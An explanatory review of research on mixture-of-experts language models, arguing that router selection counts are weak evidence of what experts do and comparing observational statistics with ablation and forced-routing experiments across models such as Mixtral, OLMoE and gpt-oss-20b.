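# When router statistics mislead about what mixture-of-experts components do

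## What does the router do, and what can be measured about it?

A mixture of experts is a neural network in which each input passes through only a small part of the network. Language models use the design because it lets them store more parameters (learned numbers) without a matching increase in the number they compute with for each word. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, stores 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them on each word or word-piece. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on the sparse version, already includes the step that matters most here, which is to score all the parts, keep the few with the highest scores and skip the rest.

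In an ordinary ("dense") model, every word passes through every part. A mixture of experts sends each word through only some of its parts, so anyone who can run the model can record which parts processed each word, and can collect millions of these records in an afternoon. Whether we can infer from these records that one part specializes in chemistry and another in French depends on what the router computes.

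### One layer, step by step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For each token position, it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, which has 2,880 entries in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model is a stack of layers (24 in gpt-oss-20b), and each layer updates the hidden state twice. First, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions. Then a feed-forward sublayer processes each position on its own. Each sublayer adds its update to the hidden state, so the hidden state is a running sum of the layers' updates so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into next-token probabilities.

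A mixture of experts changes only the feed-forward half. In place of one large network the layer has N smaller ones, the experts, plus a router. For gpt-oss-20b the sequence runs as follows, going by OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the walk-through in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026):

1. The layer rescales the incoming vector to a standard size. Call the result x.
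2. The router multiplies x by a matrix with one row per expert and adds a constant for each. Out come 32 scores. Constants aside, an expert scores high when x points the same way as that expert's row.
3. The router keeps the four highest scores. This is top-k routing, with k = 4. The other 28 experts do not run on this token at all.
4. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the four scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These are the routing weights.
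5. Each selected expert processes x and produces a vector. The layer multiplies each vector by its routing weight, adds the four together, and adds the sum to the residual stream.

As a formula, with S for the set of selected experts, $g_i(x)$ for the routing weight of expert i and $E_i(x)$ for its output, the layer's update is

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

A routing count records S but not g, which other statistics can recover, or E, what the expert does with the token.

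The next layer repeats this process with a different router and different experts, so a label like "expert 7" is ambiguous unless the layer is also given. One token in gpt-oss-20b therefore goes through 24 selections and 96 expert runs, and each selection picks one of 35,960 possible sets of four experts.

Models differ in step 4, and the difference affects how to read the weights. Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b take the softmax over the selected scores only. OLMoE, a fully open research model, takes it over all 64 experts and then keeps the top eight, according to the layer equation in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a router with four experts and k = 2 produces the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. Mixtral's rule gives the two selected experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27. OLMoE's rule gives them 0.64 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.12 goes to experts that don't run. When OLMoE's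 router scores all 64 experts equally, the eight selected experts get a total weight of only 0.125, so the layer's output is smaller on such tokens. This can't happen under Mixtral's rule, because the selected weights always sum to 1.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. A few layers that look like mixtures of experts have no learned router. The first several layers of DeepSeek-V4, for example, assign experts by a fixed hash function of the token's identity (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Expert counts from those layers reflect only the text's vocabulary and an arbitrary lookup rule.

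Six models recur in the research:

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer (N) | Selected per token (k) | k/N | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 25% | none |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 1 or 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | none |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | none |

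The entry for Qwen1.5-MoE is odd because two papers disagree on the number of shared experts. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) lists four, while *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) lists one. Presumably both mean the same block of parameters, seen either as four narrow networks or as one wide one. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the first of the 27 layers is dense and has no router. Mixtral is the outlier, with few, large experts and a quarter of them running at a time, so findings may not carry over between Mixtral and the other models.

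### What a researcher can record without touching the model

The simplest statistic is the utilisation rate, or routing frequency, which is the share of tokens in a body of text for which the router selects a given expert. The router selects exactly k of a layer's N experts for each token, so the average rate across the layer is k/N. In OLMoE that average is 12.5%, so an expert at 20% is used much more than average and one at 3% much less. An expert's rate can change with the text used to measure it.

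The same rate can be computed on one kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues call this domain specialization and define it as the number of tokens from domain D that go to expert i, divided by all tokens from D. It is easy to confuse with the fraction of the expert's tokens that come from D, which can be very different. For example, arXiv papers make up about half a percent of OLMoE's training data. An expert that processed every arXiv token and 12% of all other tokens would have a perfect score for arXiv, but about 96% of the tokens it processed would come from other text.

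If the router never selects an expert anywhere in a text, it follows from the layer equation that zeroing that expert's output changes nothing the model computes on that text. A selection count of zero is therefore enough to determine the effect of removing the expert, but only for that text. A nonzero selection rate, even one as low as 0.1%, is not enough.

Mean routing weight is the average of $g_i$ over the tokens for which the router selected expert i. Under Mixtral's rule, the average over all uses in a layer is always 1/k, so only differences between experts are informative. Under OLMoE's rule, this average can also vary, which makes comparisons between models awkward.

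"Routing entropy" can refer to two different measurements. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is zero when all the probability is on one option and largest when it is spread evenly; for 64 experts the maximum is about 4.16. Some researchers compute it from the router's probabilities on a single token, where a low value means a clear preference. Others compute it from the experts' shares of all the traffic in a layer, where a high value means even use. A router can easily have a clear preference on every token while traffic across the layer is perfectly even, so "high routing entropy" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which of the two was computed.

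Activation norm is computed from E instead of S. It is the length of the vector that an expert produces, averaged over tokens. One reason to measure it, which Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back*, is that a selected expert may output a vector close to zero. Their own measure multiplies the output's length by the gate weight, $g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|$, which gives the size of what the expert adds to the residual stream. This is much closer to measuring an expert's effect than a count is, but it still doesn't measure the effect itself, since a large addition may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

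Every number in this group comes from running the unmodified model and recording what it does, so all of them, simple or sophisticated, are observational evidence.

### What a researcher can change

The usual measure of a change's effect is the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 10% gives 2.30. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. An extra 0.01 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about one percent of its value, while an extra 2 nats cuts it to roughly a seventh, for instance from 50% to 7%.

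Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with a neutral value, such as its average. Engmann and colleagues set the output of one active expert to zero at one token position, leave the other experts and their weights unchanged, run the rest of the model, and measure the change in loss at that position. In OLMoE, on encyclopedia text, removing the active expert with the highest routing weight raised the loss by an average of 0.009 nats in the first layer and 0.082 in the last. These increases are small, but they are averages of a lopsided distribution. When the researchers removed seven of the eight active experts in the last layer, the mean increase was 0.43 nats, but the median was below 0.02, and at one position in twenty the increase was more than 2.6.

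Another way to ablate an expert is to exclude it before selection, so that the next-highest-scoring expert replaces it. This measures something slightly different, namely what the expert can do that its substitute can't, so the two procedures can give different numbers.

Reweighting is a gentler intervention than ablation. The researcher multiplies an expert's routing weight by some factor, and a factor of zero gives ablation by zeroing.

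Forced selection changes S, sending a token through experts that the router did not pick. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each token of correct solutions to hard maths problems, it tried 32 other sets of eight experts, drawn at random from the 32 highest scorers with a preference for higher scores, and measured the probability each set gave to the actual next token. For 79% of tokens, the choice of set hardly mattered, with the router's set giving 99.6% and the best alternative 99.8%. But on the 7% of tokens where the alternatives did badly on average, the router's set gave 40% and the best of the sampled sets gave 61%.

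Part of that last gap is an artefact, because the best of 33 sets, picked after seeing the answer, will always owe something to luck. The ranking of the router's set is better evidence. It came first on 0.8% of those difficult tokens, while a random set would come first on about 3%. It was in the top ten slightly more often than chance, 37% against 30%, so the router may be avoiding some bad choices. Still, on the tokens where the choice of experts makes a real difference, selection is poor evidence that the selected experts were the most useful ones available. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training, where the prediction loss depends only on the set that ran.

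Steering is any sustained intervention meant to shift a model's behaviour. The researcher adds a vector to the hidden state, or raises or lowers the router scores of chosen experts, and continues to do so as the model runs. It matters whether the intervention applies in the prompt phase (while the model processes its input), the generation phase (while it produces its answer), or both. It also matters which phase recorded statistics come from.

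### Observation and intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, and evidence from one rung does not by itself support claims on the next. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to research on how language models work internally. Take a hypothetical expert 12. The first rung, association, asks whether the router selects expert 12 more often on chemistry text. The second, intervention, asks whether removing expert 12 makes the model worse at chemistry text. The third, the counterfactual, asks whether the model would have got a particular question wrong without expert 12, when it in fact got that question right.

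The router can select expert 12 often on chemistry text even if the model's knowledge of chemistry doesn't depend on that expert. Chemistry text is full of digits, subscripts and brackets, and expert 12 might process digits. The router would then select it just as often on invoices and football tables, and removing it would damage arithmetic but leave knowledge of chemistry untouched. Or expert 12 might contribute something about chemistry that three other experts also contribute, so removing it would change very little. The router's selection counts would look the same in all these cases.

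An expert has routing specialisation to the extent that the tokens it receives differ from the layer's usual mix. It has functional specialisation to the extent that its effect on the model's output is confined to a particular kind of task or token. Herbst and colleagues estimate functional specialisation by translating an expert's output vector into the tokens it makes more likely. This is closer to function than a count is, but it also leaves the model unaltered, so it stays on the first rung.

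The third rung is a little unusual in neural networks because a researcher can rerun the same prompt without the expert and see what comes out, whereas a doctor can't rerun the same patient without the drug. Joshi and colleagues accept such a result for the one run it describes, but caution that it doesn't extend to other inputs without a model of what stays fixed and what varies. They hold second-rung results to a similar standard. An ablation that changes refusals shows only that intervening there changes refusals under the tested conditions, not that researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal.

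In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the methods behind them allowed. They assigned claims to rungs largely by verb ("encodes", "mediates"), so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

The same gap has appeared before with other quantities that are easy to record. Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each input word. Jain and Wallace (2019) found in *Attention is not Explanation* that these weights correlate only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights can yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this depends on what one counts as an explanation. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classification. Adebayo, Gilmer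 and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some kinds barely change when one replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, while others, such as plain gradients, pass that test. Engmann and colleagues present routing statistics as the next such case and run their own test of them.

### Two experts, one product

A small calculation shows how far use and importance can come apart even when every measurement is correct. Consider ablating an expert at one position at a time and looking at the loss there. Where the router did not select the expert, nothing changes. So the expert's average effect over all tokens is

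$$\text{average effect} = \text{utilisation rate} \times \text{average effect per use}.$$

Suppose the router selects expert A for 40% of tokens, and removing A raises the loss on those tokens by 0.01 nats each. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 nats. Suppose the router selects expert B for only 1% of tokens, but removing B raises the loss on those tokens by 2 nats each. The average increase is then 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats, five times as large as for A, even though B is used a fortieth as often. A ranking by utilisation rate would put A far ahead of B, so someone using it to choose which experts to delete would delete B before A.

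The router's counts measure only the first factor. In most models, that factor varies little between experts because training usually includes a load-balancing method that pushes them towards equal use.

The numbers for A and B are invented, and B's are somewhat extreme. An average of 2 nats per use is about 25 times the 0.082 that Engmann and colleagues measured in OLMoE's last layer, though their figure averages over many experts and would hide one like B if it existed. The example also assumes a particular collection of text. If B's kind of token made up a fifth of the collection, B's average effect would be twenty times larger, even with the same model.

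The product also leaves out an expert's effects on later positions, and this omission is harder to repair. What an expert writes at one position stays in the residual stream, where attention sublayers at later positions can read it in later layers. For example, an expert might add information at a person's name that the model needs forty tokens later, to predict who did something. Removing that expert might not change the loss at the name itself. The formula would then give it an average effect of zero, and so would any experiment that, like the one by Engmann and colleagues, measures the loss only at the position of the ablation. Switching the expert off for a whole passage captures these later effects. But then removing the expert at one token can raise the loss at another, even one where the router never selected the expert, so the average no longer splits into a rate of use and a same-position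 effect per use.

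## What have routing counts shown about specialisation?

Researchers who count expert selections have reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other. Mixtral routes tokens from biology abstracts and philosophy papers to its experts in almost the same proportions, while in OLMoE some experts clearly favour certain kinds of text. One group has found that routing follows the meaning of a word, and another has found that a handful of experts dominate regardless of subject. Differences in which tokens each group counted and what they averaged over explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

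### Domains and tokens

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts specialised in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They ran the model on parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and recorded how often each expert was used in the first layer, a middle layer and the last. In all three layers, the rates were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of computer-generated maths exercises gave slightly different rates, mostly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to the artificial and narrow language of the exercises.

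"Mixtral of Experts" does report regularities on a smaller scale. The word "self" in Python code, the word "Question" in English, and the tokens that indent code each often went through the same expert. Consecutive tokens also tended to share experts. In the middle layer, they had the same top-scoring expert 24–28% of the time, compared with only about 14% in the first layer and 12.5% for random assignment. Mixtral's router is therefore far from arbitrary, even though its averages by domain are almost flat.

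Both things can be true because a utilisation rate counts many unlike tokens together. An expert might process a quarter of the tokens in biology abstracts and a quarter of those in philosophy papers, but the first group could be mostly protein names and the second mostly "therefore" and "however". Equal rates rule out a preference for one domain, but they don't show that the expert receives similar tokens in both, let alone that it does the same thing with them.

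Results were similar for OpenMoE, another early open model. According to the summary in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2025), its developers found no coherent pattern when they compared routing across topics, languages and tasks, but they did find experts that favoured particular tokens, such as special characters or auxiliary verbs. Several other groups reported much the same about their own models, and the usual conclusion was that routing depends mainly on token identity (which token it is) and hardly at all on what the text is about.

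OLMoE fits that conclusion less well. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the share of each domain's tokens that went to each expert in OLMoE and Mixtral. Many of OLMoE's experts had shares well above or below the average of 12.5% on specialised domains, and much closer to it on a general web crawl. Mixtral's experts stayed near their average of 25% in every layer and on every domain.

Since the measure was the same, the difference must lie in the models. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers "upcycled" it, which means they started all the experts from the feed-forward network of an already trained dense model. If so, the experts may still hold similar knowledge. Mixtral's experts are also far fewer and larger, which could explain the difference too, because an expert that receives a quarter of all tokens on average has less room to specialise. Comparing two models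 isn't enough to separate these explanations.

A web crawl mixes recipes, news, forum posts and many other kinds of text. An expert receives more than its share of tokens from some kinds and less from others, and these differences cancel in the total. Flat counts on general text would therefore be expected both from a router that doesn't specialise and from one that specialises in many narrow ways.

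### The same word in two senses

Olson and colleagues tested whether token identity alone determines routing, in which case the word "carry" would go to the same experts whether someone carries a tent or sound carries over water. They studied six models from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families, the largest with about 670 billion parameters. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. Each prompt asked the model to define the word in its sentence and then supplied the opening of an answer, ending in the word itself, so the two prompts in a pair differed only in the earlier context.

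They then counted how many experts the two prompts had in common in each layer. Raw counts aren't comparable between models, because two random choices of k experts out of N already share k²/N experts on average. With o for the number of shared experts, the corrected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N},$$

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical selections. DeepSeek-R1 selects eight of 256 experts, so chance gives an overlap of 0.25 experts, and sharing six of the eight gives a score of 0.74.

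In all six models, the overlap was higher when the word had the same sense in both sentences, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. A second test kept the sentence and changed the word, for example replacing "glorious" with either "splendid" or "notable" in a sentence about a show. On average over many such triples, the replacement closer in meaning preserved more of the routing in all six models.

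The effects are statistically solid but small, a few hundredths on the corrected scale. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.05 would amount to 0.4 of an expert out of eight. The first test also has a confound, because two sentences that use a word in the same sense are probably similar in topic and phrasing too. The experiment therefore shows that context changes routing when the token stays the same, but it is less clear that the word's sense causes the change. Some effect of context was to be expected, because the hidden state that the router scores already carries information from earlier words.

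Experts could also specialise in meanings much narrower than "biology" or "law". In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for what an expert's tokens have in common. This auxiliary network rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features, many of which a person can describe in a phrase. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection. They sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into. They reasoned that the count would be one if every expert had a single coherent subject. Twenty features picked at random would fall into about 17 clusters.

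The averages were 11.3 clusters per expert in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert serves a bundle of mostly unrelated narrow features. Expecting a subject expert to have only one cluster is too strict, since anatomy, drugs and hospital procedures could easily fall into three clusters for a medical expert, but eleven is still a lot.

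A router with such bundles would also produce flat averages. Lasy and colleagues report that routing across the subsets of the Pile stays close to proportional in their work too, as it did in Mixtral. If an expert takes one kind of token from legal text, another from chemistry and a third from Python code, it can be selective about each and still have an ordinary utilisation rate everywhere. (Herbst and colleagues see more unity in experts and describe them as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX.)

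A bundle might also just mean that the router has learned to divide work among the experts poorly. Lasy and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models perform too well for that to be true. Their argument is weak, because in earlier studies cited by Olson and colleagues, models with random routing did about as well as those with learned routing.

### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim against specialisation. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each question they recorded the router's probabilities for all the experts in a layer, by default at the last token only. They averaged these probabilities within each domain and listed the k experts with the highest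 averages.

The lists were nearly the same for every domain. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of lists by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of 0.78, so a typical pair of domains differed by one expert or none. Two random lists of eight from OLMoE's 64 experts would have a similarity of about 0.07.

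From these lists, Wang and colleagues extracted what they call a standing committee. An expert qualifies if it makes the top k in more than 80% of the domains. From the qualifying experts, they keep each one that no other beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank. In the layers they present as representative, committees have two to five members and receive between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight. The highest share goes to four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They conclude that specialisation is much rarer than people believe, and that a central group of experts handles reasoning and syntax while the others supply domain knowledge.

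The overlap is much less surprising given that the researchers compared routing at the last token. MMLU prompts commonly end in the same words for every subject, often "Answer:". If these prompts did, the researchers were comparing routing for the same token each time, and token identity alone could produce most of the overlap. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't give the wording of its prompts.

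Some of the paper's own numbers fit it well. Wang and colleagues measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert receives everything. For a single token, top-k routing by itself forces the coefficient up to at least 1 − k/N, because all but k experts get nothing:

| Model | Minimum for a single token (1 − k/N) | Reported average over the exam |
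|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.938 | 0.947 |

Routing averaged over an entire exam is thus almost as concentrated as routing for a single token could be. This would happen if nearly all the records came from the same token in similar contexts, or if the calculation dropped every expert outside a domain's top k before averaging. Either way, the high coefficients add little to the finding that the same experts recur. The minimum coefficient rises as the pool of experts grows, which could also explain the higher value for Qwen3. Wang and colleagues take that value as a sign that larger pools strengthen the dominance of a few experts.

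A similar calculation makes the 70.5% figure less striking. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six routed experts per token. If it selected the same six every time and weighted them equally, any four of them would receive 66.7% of the weight.

Wang and colleagues also tested text without a shared exam format. They applied their procedure to 1,000 web documents in ten languages, grouped into four language families or regions, and again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with one to four members and 12–66% of the weight. This counts against the idea that committees exist only because of the exam's wording. But in the 14 layers for which the paper lists both committees, only eight of the 32 exam committee members are also in the web committee for the same layer. About one would be expected by chance, so some experts do recur across very different text, but three quarters of the supposedly invariant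 membership changes with the kind of text.

Committee membership also depends on k. When Wang and colleagues changed OLMoE's k from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained. At k = 4, 17% remained, and at k = 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did. They interpret this as a core that can partly reorganise. The selection rule probably contributes to the turnover, since OLMoE's committees have only one to three members per layer and a small change in rank can remove an expert. Whatever the cause, a list of members at one setting is a poor guide to which experts are central to the model.

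The evidence for what committees do is weaker. In a case study, words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to the same committee members, while chemical symbols and financial jargon showed no stable link to any expert. However, Wang and colleagues counted a link between a token and an expert only if it appeared in at least three domains. A chemical symbol is unlikely to meet that threshold, even if the router consistently sends it to the same experts within chemistry, whereas "the" appears in all nine domains.

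The first version of the paper was purely observational and listed ablation as future work. A later version adds an experiment on DeepSeek-V2-Lite that blocked one layer's committee and rescaled the remaining routing weights. Blocking the committee in the first layer cut accuracy on the exam from 39% to 19%, and blocking it in layer 26 cut accuracy to 3%. The experiment didn't include a comparison with blocking other experts, chosen at random or matched for use, so it can't show that committee members are special.

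With layer 26 blocked, the model answered 3% of the exam questions correctly and 59% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other 38%. Guessing at random on the questions it did answer would have got about 15% of the exam right. The most likely explanation for the lower score is that many of the "wrong" answers were not sensible choices among the four options, in which case the experiment measured damage to the model's output format at least as much as damage to its reasoning.

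### Different neurons in the same expert

The studies described so far all treat an expert as a single unit. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examine the neurons inside each expert. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons. For each token, a neuron computes one number, called its activation, and multiplies a fixed output vector by that number. The expert's output is the sum of the resulting vectors.

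Zhou and colleagues score how much a neuron contributes on a body of text. With $a_t$ for its activation on token t, w for its output vector, and $g_t$ for the routing weight of its expert (zero if the router did not select the expert), the score is

$$I = \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (g_t\, a_t)^2}.$$

A neuron can score high because it responds strongly, because its output vector is long, or because the router often selects its expert and gives it a large weight. Like other measures of size, the score does not measure whether the contribution helps.

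They computed it for six models on nine groups of documents. Chat, maths, medicine and Chinese each supplied one group of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, and the ninth group was code. They split each group in half and, in each layer, took the top 6.25% of neurons for each half. Two halves of the same group shared 58–74% of the selected neurons, depending on the model, while two different groups shared 15–24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

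| Model | Overlap within a group | Overlap between groups | Correlation with routing | Correlation after correcting for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 20% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66% | 19% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70% | 19% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 58% | 15% | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| OLMoE | 74% | 24% | 0.64 | 0.20 |

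"Domain" is a loose label for these groups, because the two halves of a group come from the same datasets and so share templates and phrasing as well as a subject. Format has a large effect on overlap. When Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary text with multiple-choice questions on the same subject or in the same language, the overlap averaged only 35%. But format doesn't explain all of the difference between groups. When they compared only groups in the same format, same-group overlap still exceeded different-group overlap by more than 40 percentage points.

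Token identity explains part of the sharing between domains. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tokens that occur in every group (six to eleven, depending on the model). In OLMoE, the overlap between different groups doubled to 48%. But across the six models, the gap between same-group and different-group overlap kept 74–91% of its size. The models use different neurons for the same few common tokens in different kinds of text, so token identity alone can't explain routing.

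The score includes routing, but routing doesn't explain the whole pattern, because different domains also use different neurons within the experts they share. If routing explained everything, each expert would have one fixed ranking of its neurons, and domains would differ only in how many neurons were selected from the top of each ranking. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the selected neurons of two domains would then overlap by 40% in OLMoE, but they observed an overlap of 24%.

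To connect the neurons with routing preferences, they took the neurons selected for exactly one domain and asked which experts held more of a domain's neurons than its share of the layer would predict. These experts made up 13–23% of the total and held 66–83% of the domain's exclusive neurons. On the other half of the documents, the router also tended to favour the experts that were rich in a domain's neurons when processing that domain. The median correlation was between 0.37 and 0.67. (The range of 0.42–0.71 in the paper's introduction matches a variant of the score that leaves out the size of the routing weight.)

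Some of that correlation comes from how neurons are scored. A neuron accumulates score only on tokens that reach its expert, so an expert that receives more maths tokens will tend to have more high-scoring maths neurons. When Zhou and colleagues divided out the number of tokens each expert received, the correlations fell to 0.16–0.38 but stayed positive in all six models. A claim that routing preferences reveal what is inside an expert should rest on these smaller correlations.

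This picture is compatible with both sides of the older dispute. An expert might have 50 neurons that matter mainly for maths, 30 that matter mainly for medicine, and several hundred that matter to many domains or hardly at all. If the router sent it maths tokens somewhat more often than usual, its counts would show a mild preference for maths, as in OLMoE, while a list of its tokens would look like a jumble. However, all six models have at least 60 experts per layer, so extending the explanation to Mixtral's eight large experts goes beyond the evidence.

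Routing counts can even stay nearly the same while the contents of the experts change, so a researcher who tracks only utilisation rates can miss the change. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE through training and selected 240 cases in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts from one saved version to the next, but the ranking of neurons by score changed noticeably. On fresh text, 209 of the 240 cases met both conditions again.

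All of this evidence is observational, but Zhou and colleagues also ran an ablation. They removed the top 10% of neurons for one domain from every layer and tested the model on tasks from that domain. Without the code neurons, none of the six models solved more than 0.4% of the problems on two programming tests, though the best had solved over 90% before the ablation. Removing either set of maths neurons reduced scores on grade-school maths problems to about 1% or less. Removing a random 10% of neurons lowered scores by at most 16 points.

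In one exception, Qwen1.5-MoE's accuracy on a medical test rose from 15% to 46% after Zhou and colleagues removed its neurons for medical multiple-choice questions. Before the removal, the model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. Afterwards it mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are more often correct. They rightly don't count this as an improvement in medical ability.

The ablation is strong evidence that the high-scoring neurons matter, but weaker evidence that they are specialised. The researchers included neurons shared by several domains in the sets they removed, and they tested each damaged model only on tasks from the matching domain. A model that could no longer write coherent text would also score zero on programming. To find out whether the code neurons are specific to code, one would have to remove them and test the model on another subject, such as history.

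## Why does a token go to one expert rather than another?

The immediate reason a token goes to expert 12, for example, is that its hidden state points in much the same direction as that expert's row in the router's matrix. The router has no direct information about subjects or tasks. This alignment doesn't show what else the hidden states sent to one expert have in common, or whether expert 12 was the best choice.

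### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that expert specialisation follows from the geometry of hidden states. They start from the fact that the router is linear. If R is the router's matrix and x and x′ are the rescaled hidden states of two tokens, the tokens' scores differ by R(x − x′), since any constants that the router adds cancel out. R can stretch a vector by at most a factor of ‖R‖, so two tokens with close hidden states must get close scores for every expert.

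Proposition 1 refines this, using the fact that hidden states don't fill all the available directions evenly. Take a large set of hidden states and find the few directions that account for most of their length. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying along those main directions. Then

$$\lVert Rx - Rx' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert R\,\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi (x - x') \rVert \;+\; \lVert R\,(I - \Pi)(x - x') \rVert .$$

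The difference between the router scores for x and x′ is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the size of the difference between the hidden states along the main directions, multiplied by the most the router can stretch such a difference. The second is the size of the router's output when applied to the rest of the difference. The proof splits x − x′ into its parts along and outside the main directions, then applies the triangle inequality. The second term is small when hidden states have little of their length outside the main directions.

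The proposition holds for any linear map, even a matrix of random numbers, so it doesn't show what a router has learned. The bound is also loose: in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual differences in scores fell far below it, and it was not much tighter than the simple bound with ‖R‖. The measurements are more informative. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared all pairs of tokens within a sample of 16 web texts, in the middle layer of each of five models, and found that pairs with very similar hidden states got very similar scores.

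But similar scores don't guarantee the same experts, because top-k selection has a sharp cut-off. If the eighth expert scores 1.00 and the ninth 0.99, a change of 0.02 can swap them. When the researchers kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions in the hidden states, the top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but a different expert took sixth place for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may be swaps with fifth or seventh place, which leave the selected set unchanged. Still, directions that the proposition treats as a remainder can affect the lower half of a selection.

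### Different hidden states can share experts

Tokens can have similar router scores without having similar hidden states. Among pairs of tokens with very different hidden states, some had very different scores and others had similar ones. This is possible because the router has far fewer outputs than inputs. In gpt-oss-20b, it turns 2,880 numbers into 32 scores, so two inputs can differ in at least 2,848 independent directions and still get the same scores. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but its plots support only "sufficient".

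Unrelated directions can also raise the same score. If an expert's row is the sum of two perpendicular directions, one found in C preprocessor directives and the other in the names of spices, a token with either would score high. Lasy and colleagues found an expert that specializes in both. They suggest that such pairings are useful because features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. They leave open whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing. Proposition 1 can't settle this either, since a hidden state may well carry information about both.

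A token's hidden state also depends on the words before it. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence as in a programming context. In later layers, the two contexts shared fewer experts. This agrees with what Olson and colleagues found for words with two senses.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the same pattern in whole texts when they averaged the hidden states within each of 100 web texts and 100 maths texts. In all five models, texts with similar averages used similar experts, and a web text and a maths text were usually less alike than two texts from the same collection. This could explain the domain preferences in OLMoE without any expert being dedicated to maths. Maths texts have hidden states in a somewhat different region, and some experts' router rows point towards that region.

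### Three tests of what routing reveals

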